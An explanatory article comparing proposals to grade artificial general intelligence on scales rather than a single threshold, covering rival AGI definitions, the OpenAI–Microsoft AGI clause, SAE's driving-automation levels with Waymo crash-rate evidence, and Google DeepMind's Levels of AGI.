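# Grading artificial general intelligence on a scale instead of by a single threshold

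## Why some researchers want grades instead of a yes-or-no threshold

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system at least as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks, though authors differ on which tasks and which humans. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a little-noticed 1997 article, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, came up with it again a few years later when some colleagues needed a book title. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term caught on among researchers who thought their field had become too focused on machines that do one thing, like the chess computer Deep Blue. For that purpose, they didn't need to define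 exactly how general a system had to be.

Most people now treat AGI as a threshold that a system either has or has not crossed. Others would replace the threshold with a graded scale, either an ordered set of levels or a continuous score. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a much-discussed set of levels in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). Several such proposals borrow from the numbered levels that engineers use for driving automation.

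### One generation of models, several verdicts

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind defines it as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning, defines it as a system that can efficiently acquire skills outside its training data. The same system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. One that matches people at most cognitive tasks but needs constant supervision meets DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's, which requires autonomy (how much a system does without human direction) and better-than-human work. Chollet's definition does not count existing skill, so a system that learns quickly but knows little could qualify, while one that knows nearly everything but learns slowly could not.

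The disagreement is not hypothetical. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3. About two weeks later, in *AGI is Here*, a forum post, the writer declared that these models were AGI, because they could do what the writer would have asked of AGI in 2018: reason about new problems, make plans, achieve goals. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, looked at models of the same period and answered no. He granted that they recalled text better than any human and completed coding tasks of several hours at an expert level. But he judged that nearly anyone could beat them at running a project that lasts longer than two or three days, at navigating visually, at dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, and at learning from experience over longer than about a week. (His list describes early 2026, and some of its items may date fast.)

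These two verdicts hardly conflict over what the models can do, but they use different standards for AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, used a third standard when he said in an interview that AGI had already arrived. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he had in mind an agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that when Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made new claims in September 2026, neither named a definition or a test.

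People who defend a threshold usually claim that there is a fact about which side of it a system is on, and that crossing it matters more than a step of the same size elsewhere. People who propose a graded scale need to claim only that systems can be put in order and that a system's place in the order is worth knowing. But only a continuous score avoids thresholds altogether, since a scale of five levels has four of them, and each needs a test as much as a single AGI threshold does.

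### The argument for grades

The argument for grades begins with the claim that abilities grow gradually. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once viewed AGI as a discontinuous moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now views the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said much the same in a 2024 interview. In 2026, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described progress toward AGI as "70 to 80% there", an estimate that fits a scale better than a threshold. These statements are more testimony than evidence of gradual growth, and they come from people who watch the systems develop and also sell them.

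*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* takes the opposing view that some important capabilities are either present or absent. Its example is Turing-completeness, the ability to run any computation given enough memory and time. A machine either has this property or lacks it, and surprisingly simple machines can have it. If general intelligence were like that, there would be a real threshold, even if it were hard to find. But a Turing-complete machine with a tiny memory still solves very few problems, so even a sharp change inside a system could produce only a gradual rise in what it gets done. A scale of performance (how well a system does a given task) would still be informative, though it would be wrong to claim that no point on the scale is special.

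AI abilities also grow unevenly, which is a bigger problem for a single threshold than gradual growth is. AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so years could pass between a system meeting one definition of AGI and meeting the next. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, points out that if AI had moved smoothly from mouse to chimp to human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and nobody would have had to choose between them.

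One can make this precise. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, treats AGI as a property that a system has only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a way of scoring, and a budget of resources such as computing power, time and tools. His basic measure of generality is an average:

$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the system, $\tau$ is a task drawn from the distribution $\mu$, $B$ is the budget, and $\Pi$ is the score on that task. Majumdar concludes that calling a system AGI without stating these things is an undefined claim, which is worse than a false one.

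A small change in the mix of test tasks can flip a yes-or-no verdict while barely changing the score. An invented system might score 0.95 on tasks lasting an hour and 0.40 on tasks lasting a week, with the pass mark set at 0.70. If hour-long tasks make up 80% of the mix, the system averages 0.84 and passes. If they make up 20%, it averages 0.51 and fails. A change that large is a problem for scores as well as thresholds, since the score also moves a lot. But if the share of hour-long tasks drops only from 55% to 54%, the average falls from 0.7025 to 0.697, and the system goes from passing to failing. In general, if scores run from 0 to 1, replacing one task in a hundred can shift the average by at most 0.01, but that can be enough to change the verdict when the average is near the pass mark.

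Averages have this advantage, but not every kind of grade does. Suppose a grade guarantees that the system scores at least 0.9 on 95% of tasks. If the system already fails badly on the other 5%, a slight increase in the share of those failures breaks the guarantee, and the score that can be guaranteed on 95% of tasks may drop from 0.9 to nearly zero. Majumdar uses the term "cliff sets" for groups of tasks where performance drops like this and which can start to affect the grade after a tiny shift in the mix of tasks.

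The argument depends most on the premise that no point in this growth is special. Todd partly agrees, calling the scales of capability and generality (the range of tasks a system can do) continuous and the point where one starts saying "AGI" ultimately arbitrary. But he still thinks the human level is the natural place for a line. An AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, whereas one that can do nearly everything they can would be more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species. It could also do AI research and so speed up the development of its successors.

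That last possibility, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, is probably the best candidate for a privileged point. According to an essay OpenAI published, the current pace of progress could lead to it. But it depends on only one ability. A system with uneven abilities might automate AI research while still failing at jobs that most adults can do, and Todd himself accepts that this could happen before AI can do most other work. So the premise, as people usually state it, seems too strong. Special points may well exist, but there is little reason to expect one where performance, averaged over everything people do, reaches the human level.

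A single threshold can hide differences between systems on both sides of it. The forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* separates three stages. "Baby AGI" solves new problems at a level well within the human range but below the average, "weak AGI" reasons at a human level but may lack things like long-term memory, and "strong AGI" does everything an average person can do on a computer. The writer worries that if people reserve "AGI" for a distant milestone, they can watch systems pass through the lower stages and record no change. Above the threshold, a system that just matches people and one that outperforms everyone both count as "AGI".

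### Borders that matter on arrival

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to the Bay Area as a destination for a driver. Someone leaving Chicago doesn't need to decide whether the Bay Area includes Santa Cruz, because the direction is the same either way. Near the end of the drive, they need a more specific destination to know which exit to take. Toner similarly describes AGI as a fuzzy cloud. The concept was useful from a distance but stopped being useful once AI systems were inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'.

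The comparison also helps interpret disagreement over whether AGI has arrived. The essay from 虎嗅网 treats this disagreement as proof that AGI has not arrived, since a real crossing would have settled the question. An earlier forum post, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It’s Near*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of disagreement. It argues that the word has lost its meaning, as "Let's go to New York!" does in Times Square. If Irving is right, people should expect to disagree for as long as the car is somewhere among the borders. That stretch could be short or long, and its length can't be inferred from the disagreement.

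It is less clear that the comparison favours grades, because a driver who has arrived needs an address rather than a grade. Toner advises dropping the term "AGI" and naming the milestone one has in mind, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, or AI that could keep itself running without people to supply energy and chips. Each of these is still a threshold, and each is on a different quantity. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) go further and want the field to stop using the concept as a guide at all. Someone who prefers grades has to explain why these milestones belong in one order, which is hard to show for jagged systems, whose abilities are uneven.

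### If capability alone does not decide impact

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, where an atomic explosion left no doubt that the builders had succeeded and the bomb had immediate consequences. They expect that no particular level of AI capability will stand out when a system reaches it, and that economic effects will come only after companies build products, train staff and reorganise, which took decades with electricity and computers. People care about AGI because of its presumed effects but have to define it by properties of the system, and how those properties translate into effects depends heavily on the environment in which people use the system. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that one could only say in retrospect that a system had been AGI, and that a company's announcement would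 give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument may appeal to people who favour grades, but it also applies to any grade read as a forecast of consequences. If capability does not determine impact, moving from level two to level three is no more a turning point than the arrival of AGI. Their objection does not apply to a grade that only describes what a system can do, though such a description can leave out a lot. They imagine a much-improved successor to OpenAI's model o3 that plays superhuman chess by downloading a chess program, cannot learn new skills on the job, and probably fails at many real tasks. They think it would arguably count as AGI. A high performance grade would also mislead unless the grader recorded the system's inability to learn. Scales of autonomy fare somewhat better, because how much people leave to a system depends partly on its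 surroundings.

Narayanan and Kapoor may also underestimate what reaching a level can trigger. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level in the company's own safety framework for its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that OpenAI restricted access to some of its cyber functions partly for that reason. The company could act without waiting for the technology to spread through the economy. However, that level concerned a single ability and OpenAI had a specific response available, while the term "AGI" doesn't identify a single ability or a specific response.

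### What a line is good for

Contracts and laws need a trigger, and OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft used AGI as one. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected the companies' statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. In Willison's summary, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", but a lawyer cannot look up what that phrase covers.

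In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a more concrete test, based on documents that OpenAI had given investors. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. If the report is right, the parties defined AGI by earnings instead of intelligence, and earnings depend on prices and competitors as well as on the system.

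In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep exclusive rights until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified the declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. On February 27, 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring and verifying it were unchanged.

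Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the arrangement. Under the terms both published on April 27 (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft holds a licence through 2032, now non-exclusive, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". OpenAI's announcement never mentions AGI, but Willison inferred from that phrase that the clause had ended. Quartz (2026) likewise concluded that Microsoft no longer had to assess whether OpenAI had reached AGI. According to 虎嗅网, Brockman confirmed this in September, telling reporters that the term "AGI" no longer had any bearing on the Microsoft agreement.

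The companies abandoned a threshold that nobody knew how to locate, but they still use the years 2030 and 2032 as thresholds. A speed limit is also arbitrary, but a driver can check it against a speedometer. A trigger needs to be measurable in that way far more than it needs to mark a deep division in nature. Regulators face the same difficulty with less freedom to renegotiate. Mitchell told Scientific American that variable definitions could change how policies that mention AGI apply, and the computer scientist Pei Wang called a regulation that fits all the definitions "simply impossible".

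With grades, the two companies could have attached smaller consequences to several levels, so that less depended on any single ruling, but a panel would still have had to rule on each level. Grades also make it easier to postpone an awkward declaration. When OpenAI introduced a five-level scale in 2024, Goldman (2024) used the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* to ask where AGI was.

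### One star and two stars

People sometimes describe the grades as stars, like hotel ratings, and speak of "two-star AGI", but the term has no settled definition. *What are the five levels of AGI?*, a Ben's Bites newsletter item on OpenAI's scale, joked that the company was giving itself "a single star (maybe two)", with each star standing for one of OpenAI's levels.

For illustration, about the simplest possible scale would give one star to a system that matches skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, and two stars to a system that outperforms everyone at most of them. This scale grades performance. The required range of tasks stays the same, and only the reference group, the people the system is compared with, changes. The top grade is close to what many authors call superintelligence.

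"Outperforms everyone at most tasks" could mean that, for each person, the system wins at more tasks than it loses. That standard is fairly easy to meet because people specialise. A good all-rounder loses to the cardiologist on hearts and to the tax lawyer on tax, but beats both of them at nearly everything else. Two stars should have a much harder requirement, that on most tasks the system beats every person, including the best specialist.

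On a hypothetical list of 100 tasks, a system that beats every person at 49 tasks but falls below skilled adults at the other 51 earns no star. A second system that exactly matches skilled adults at 51 tasks and fails at the other 49 earns one. The scale ranks the first system lower, even though most employers and most safety researchers would find it far more remarkable.

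## The levels of driving automation

Several AGI scales borrow from the levels of driving automation, which run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where a system can drive anywhere. Google DeepMind's researchers appeal to them when presenting their own levels of AGI. The driving levels come from J3016, a set of definitions that the engineering association SAE International first issued in January 2014.

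Long before that, in 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank at MIT described ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, a person does everything. Around the middle, a computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest, the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. J3016 is based directly on a 2013 scale of five levels for cars from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a task force largely adopted the German levels and added a sixth, for systems that can drive without limits on where or when.

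SAE has revised the document three times. SAE International (2016) clarified the differences between the lower levels, and another edition followed in June 2018. The April 2021 edition, which SAE wrote with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). The document is voluntary and provides definitions without imposing requirements on vehicles.

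### Who does what

SAE starts from the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or the horn. Choosing a destination or a departure time is not part of it, so a chauffeur whose employer decides both still performs the whole task.

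The "fallback" is what happens when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle. Either a person resumes driving, or the person or system brings the vehicle to a stable stop, such as on the hard shoulder. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system that drives well in normal conditions may be unable to stop safely once its radar fails.

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. A feature has only one operational design domain, which may include many conditions, and the feature works as designed only when all of them hold.

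These three ideas are enough to separate the levels:

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (one each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
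| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Some familiar technology counts for nothing on this scale. Automatic emergency braking leaves a car at Level 0, because it intervenes only for a moment and the driver's role stays the same. Conventional cruise control does too, since it holds a speed without responding to other traffic. (The adaptive kind, which keeps its distance from the car ahead, is Level 1.)

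"Unlimited" at Level 5 means that the system must be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world, and in all road conditions, where a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary car. It doesn't have to drive through a white-out or on a flooded road. A car that can drive on every road in the United States but stops at the Canadian border for legal reasons still qualifies.

### One commute at Levels 2, 3 and 4

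A single car could have a Level 2 feature for motorways, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams, and a Level 4 feature for parking. SAE gives a very similar combination as an example.

On the open motorway, Ana turns on the Level 2 feature. It steers and controls the speed, but she is still the driver. If a mattress falls off a lorry ahead, she has to see it and react, even if the system has avoided such obstacles a dozen times before. If she is reading her phone at the time, she is still the driver but is neglecting her role.

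Then traffic gets heavier and Ana switches to the Level 3 feature. The system performs the whole driving task, and she may stop watching the road. SAE calls her a "fallback-ready user". When the car reaches a crash scene that the feature can't get past, the system alerts her to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. Once she responds and steers around the crash, she is the driver again.

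At Level 3, Ana has to do slightly more than answer alerts. If a tyre bursts, she has to feel the car pulling to one side and act, whether or not the system alerts her. She also has to stay awake. If she sleeps through an alert, some cars will stop in their lane as a last resort, but SAE doesn't count this as the system performing the fallback, and Ana was still supposed to take over.

After the jam, Ana drives to the office herself. At the car park she gets out and uses the Level 4 feature to send the car to find a space. If one of the car's computers fails on the way, the system has to bring the car to a safe stop on its own, so nobody has to be watching. If Ana had stayed in her seat, she would have been a passenger and could have slept.

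The levels define what each party is supposed to be doing at any point on this trip. SAE describes these roles as technical and not legal, so the levels alone don't determine who would pay for a crash.

The example also shows that a level describes the feature in use, and only loosely the car. Ana's car operated at Levels 2, 3, 0 and 4 in one morning. "A Level 4 car" is shorthand for a vehicle with at least one Level 4 feature, so a buyer can learn little from the label about the parts of a journey when that feature is not in use.

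### Numbers without a ranking

SAE numbers its levels from 0 to 5 but states that they are "nominal, rather than ordinal". An ordinal scale ranks things, though not necessarily in equal steps, while a nominal scale only sorts them into kinds. SAE specifically denies that Level 4 is better or more sophisticated than Level 3, or that it must arrive later. It also rules out fractional levels, so a Level 3 feature that can stop itself safely in most situations, but not all, is still Level 3 rather than 3.7.

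Airport shuttles show why SAE takes this position. Driverless shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks, where the system has little to deal with. A Level 3 feature that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs much better technology, despite its lower number.

Still, denying that the levels form an order goes a bit far. From Level 1 upwards, the system at each level does everything it did at the level below plus something more, and SAE itself lists "a step-wise progression" among its improvements on the German scale. The levels are ordered by how much of the driving a person can give up while the feature is working, but not by the difficulty of what the system does, which depends heavily on the operational design domain.

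SAE concedes that a system's role in driving and the conditions it operates in are independent, and that it merged the two into one list for simplicity. Describing a feature at Levels 1 to 4 accurately therefore requires both the level and the operational design domain. Level 4, for example, covers both a shuttle on a fenced track and a taxi in San Francisco.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on what it designed the feature to do. It doesn't measure the level because, according to SAE, no complete set of tests could establish it. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, and a Level 5 car that gets stuck on one road doesn't drop to Level 4.

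That does not let a manufacturer pick any level it likes. If a feature sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, it is Level 3 by definition. A Level 4 vehicle can still rely on people for advice, because the system does all the driving. For example, a Level 4 taxi may stop in front of an object and wait for a remote employee to look through its cameras and confirm that the object is an empty bag.

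### The levels in law and on sale

SAE wrote the levels partly to help lawmakers define the scope of their rules, and governments have used them that way. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the US Department of Transportation had used all six levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles, and said this made J3016 the de facto global standard. Some state laws define "autonomous" vehicles roughly as those at Level 3 or above. In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, SAE's term for systems at Levels 3 to 5.

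*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, describes Level 2 systems as widely available. Its example is General Motors' Super Cruise, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert and ready to take over at all times. It calls vehicles with Level 3 systems "very rare". Mercedes-Benz began selling an early Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022, for slow traffic on motorways. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, runs robotaxis at Level 4. Nobody has built a Level 5 vehicle.

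The gap at Level 3 fits SAE's warning that the levels don't give an order of deployment. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before Drive Pilot went on sale.

### Complaints about the levels

Misunderstanding Level 2 can harm more people than misunderstanding any other level, if only because so many cars have it. The system does the visible work of steering and controlling speed, and the driver supervises it, which nobody can see. IIHS reports that the monotony of supervising tires people's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. An older IIHS special issue cites the fatal crash of a Tesla Model X in California in March 2018 as evidence that some drivers misuse such systems. One crash can't show how common misuse is, but SAE seems to accept that the problem is real, since it recommends monitoring the user mainly at Levels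 2 and 3 and notes no significant misuse at Level 1.

J3016's share of the blame for this is debatable. SAE advises against words like "self-driving" and "autonomous" because people apply them to Level 2 systems. Most drivers have probably never read the definitions, and advertisements likely influence them more than a standard does. But specialists get the levels wrong too. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), an academic review, describes a Level 4 vehicle as one that can drive unsupervised "under all conditions", which is much closer to Level 5. That description overlooks the operational design domain, and car buyers can presumably make the same mistake.

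The worry at Level 3 is the handover, because a person can stop watching the road for an hour and then have to take over within seconds. A car at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in five seconds. The system is still driving during that time, but the person has to put down whatever they were doing, work out what is happening and take over. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of regulators' reliance on the levels, cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which argues that automating a process takes away the operator's routine practice and leaves them with the hardest situations. There are so few Level 3 cars that there is little evidence from public roads of how often people manage the handover.

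The same critique objects to the rule that manufacturers assign levels by intent, and to the fact that one car can switch between several levels. Both give drivers more to keep track of. Throughout her commute, Ana had to know which feature was active and what she had to do while using it, and the two she used on the motorway required very different things of her.

Others want to replace or extend the levels. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) surveys several attempts. The chief executive and chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, proposed categories for consumer cars that depend largely on whether drivers must keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Another proposal splits Level 4 into five sublevels, from 4-A for dedicated guideways to 4-E for disorganised areas, which would give an airport shuttle and a city taxi different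 grades. *A new Taxonomy* itself grades a system on its operational design domain, its level of automation and its readiness.

Defenders of J3016 mostly reply that it is worth repairing. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) accepts some of the criticism but calls the levels a very solid basis and prefers improving them to starting again. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) repeats the complaints that the levels are ambiguous and written for engineers instead of users, but notes that no alternative has won comparable acceptance. Acceptance matters a lot for a vocabulary, whose main use is that everyone means the same thing by it, but it doesn't answer the complaint that drivers misunderstand their role.

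Renaming the levels wouldn't make the Level 3 handover any safer either. The critics have a stronger case against the numbers. Putting 3 between 2 and 4 makes conditional automation look like the natural next product after partial automation, even though SAE describes the levels as nominal categories.

### Crashes per mile

SAE explicitly states that the levels do not measure how well a system drives. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, operated at Level 4, as Waymo does. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver had hit her, and the company has since closed. Comparing how well two Level 4 systems drive requires knowing how many times each has crashed and over how many miles.

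The latest peer-reviewed comparison of this kind appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which the journal Traffic Injury Prevention published. They looked back at 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel. For the human baseline, the measured results of the people being compared, they combined police-reported crashes with the number of miles people drove, and they divided crashes into eleven types. Human Progress, a website that summarised the study, lists these reductions relative to human drivers:

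| Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Intersection, with reported injury | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 93% |
| Involving pedestrians | 92% |
| Involving cyclists | 82% |
| Involving motorcyclists | 82% |
| Side impact | 74% |

An independent check is useful because a company grading its own product deserves some suspicion. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did one for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*, which IIHS issued itself. Their main difficulty was that people and companies report different things. About half of crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, whereas robotaxi companies had to report a car that scraped its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them.

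Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation over about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues estimated that this was 68% below the human rate for the same areas and years, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million miles. They couldn't calculate a rate for Cruise or any other company, because only Waymo disclosed its driverless mileage.

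*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, they should make up a smaller share of the total, and its results agree with Waymo's on this. The comparison supports the pattern across crash types, but it can't show that the overall crash rate is lower.

There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do where they operate. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because it depends on the human baseline. Waymo's published figures covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. In San Francisco, the company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 90% lower than the human baseline of 6.71. In Phoenix, it reports 0.56, 71% lower than the baseline of 1.95. Waymo's cars had a slightly lower crash rate in Phoenix, but their advantage looks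 smaller there because the baseline is much lower.

IIHS found the opposite pattern, with a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco. (In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, on a small sample.) The difference in method was enough to reverse which of the two cities looked better. IIHS counted crashes that people would report to the police, while Waymo's figures here count injuries and correct for unreported crashes and for which parts of a city its cars use.

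The time of day also matters. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, another Waymo study, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covered 127 million miles up to September 2025. It found that people driving at the same places and times as Waymo's fleet would crash between 1.41 and 1.71 times as often as the average driver in those areas. Against that adjusted baseline, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 88%. If the adjustment were a factor of 1.5, the same record would be a 73% reduction against the average driver. Both figures can be right because they compare the cars with different drivers.

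Many newer human-driven cars have driver-assistance features, but the age of the cars explains very little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's property-damage claims were 88% lower than those for all human drivers and 86% lower than those for drivers of the latest cars. Its bodily-injury claims were 92% and 90% lower, respectively.

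All these results are limited to the cars' operational design domain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the IIHS study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. The direction of the resulting bias depends on the share of their miles that people drive on freeways. If that share is above 22%, including freeways makes people look safer than they are on ordinary streets. The newspaper also notes that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers their injury rate because there are fewer people to injure.

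Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects instead that average human safety is too low a bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Beating it is worthwhile, since robotaxis share the road with these drivers, but it doesn't show that the system is safer than a sober, attentive driver. The article adds that Waymo's cars have also driven badly without crashing, by parking in bike lanes, passing school buses and blocking emergency vehicles. A crash rate doesn't count these unless someone gets hit.

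### Carrying the levels over to AGI

Anyone who models an AGI scale on J3016 has to decide what its levels should measure. J3016 gives a driving feature a higher level when the person has less to do, while a scale of AI performance gives a system a higher level when it outperforms more people. The two ratings can easily differ. A program that answers medical questions better than most doctors, but still needs a doctor to check every answer, would rate high on a performance scale and around Level 2 in J3016's terms. Scales that grade how independently an AI system works, as OpenAI's five stages do in part, are more like J3016.

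The difference also affects who can award a grade. SAE lets manufacturers assign the levels, which makes some sense because whether a driver must supervise a system is a decision about design and instructions. But a laboratory can't simply decide that its model is as capable as a skilled adult. Someone has to test the model, and J3016 offers no help with that.

Driving is also a single activity, and a Level 5 car would have complete generality within it but might be unable to do anything else. SAE could list the parts of driving in half a page, and "anywhere a typically skilled person could reasonably drive" is unclear in borderline cases but clear enough in typical ones. Nobody has a comparable list for most of what people do with their minds, and as Majumdar's measure showed, a general system's score depends on which tasks are on the list.

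The concept of an operational design domain does transfer well to AI. A system with uneven abilities could have a level for each domain instead of one overall, since it might work without supervision on software but need constant checking on legal advice. The analogy is weaker for enforcing a domain's limits. SAE expects a Level 3 or 4 feature to prevent its own use outside its operational design domain, which is feasible when the limit is a geographic boundary or a speed. It is much harder for an AI assistant to detect that a question is outside the range where its answers are reliable.

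Finally, J3016 has no grade for driving better than people. Its definition of Level 5, the highest level, uses human drivers only as a standard for where and when a car should be able to drive. A car that met this standard would be at Level 5 whether it crashed as often as the average person or a tenth as often. Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver, but they are still at Level 4 because there are so many roads they can't use. The two-star scale described earlier, by contrast, ranks outperforming everyone above matching skilled adults across most tasks.

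## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Unlike J3016, Google DeepMind's levels of AGI grade how well a system does its tasks and how wide a range of tasks it does that well. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of their 2023 paper, starts from nine earlier ideas of what AGI might be. These include Alan Turing's imitation game and a test by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which a system has several months to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000. Morris and colleagues revised the paper as late as September 2025, but its ratings of particular systems still describe the models of September 2023.

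### Six principles

From the nine ideas, the authors drew six principles for any definition of AGI:

1. It should be about what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. The system doesn't have to think as people do, or be conscious.
2. It should cover generality and performance together. A chatbot that will attempt any sum but often gets it wrong is general without being good enough.
3. It should require cognitive tasks but not physical ones. The cognitive tasks include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help.
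4. It should be about potential. A system that could replace workers counts even if the law or its owner's caution keeps it out of the workplace.
5. The tests should resemble real tasks that people value, including ones that are awkward to score.
6. It should mark out levels on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

"Levels of AGI" places several rival definitions of AGI on one scale. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, and the paper puts that claim at Level 1. It puts Shane Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, at Level 2, and the one in OpenAI's charter at Level 4.

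Placing other definitions of AGI on this scale works when they differ only in how much they require. It works less well for OpenAI's charter, which also requires autonomy, or for Chollet's definition, which centers on learning new skills, only one of the abilities that "Levels of AGI" proposes testing. Putting OpenAI's charter as high as Level 4 is also debatable, because Level 4 means matching the top 1% of skilled people, and a system could "outperform humans" in the ordinary sense well before that.

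### The grid

The levels form a grid with six rows for performance and two columns for generality. The columns separate narrow systems, which do one task or a clearly defined set of tasks, from general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new ones.

| Level | Criterion | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
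| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
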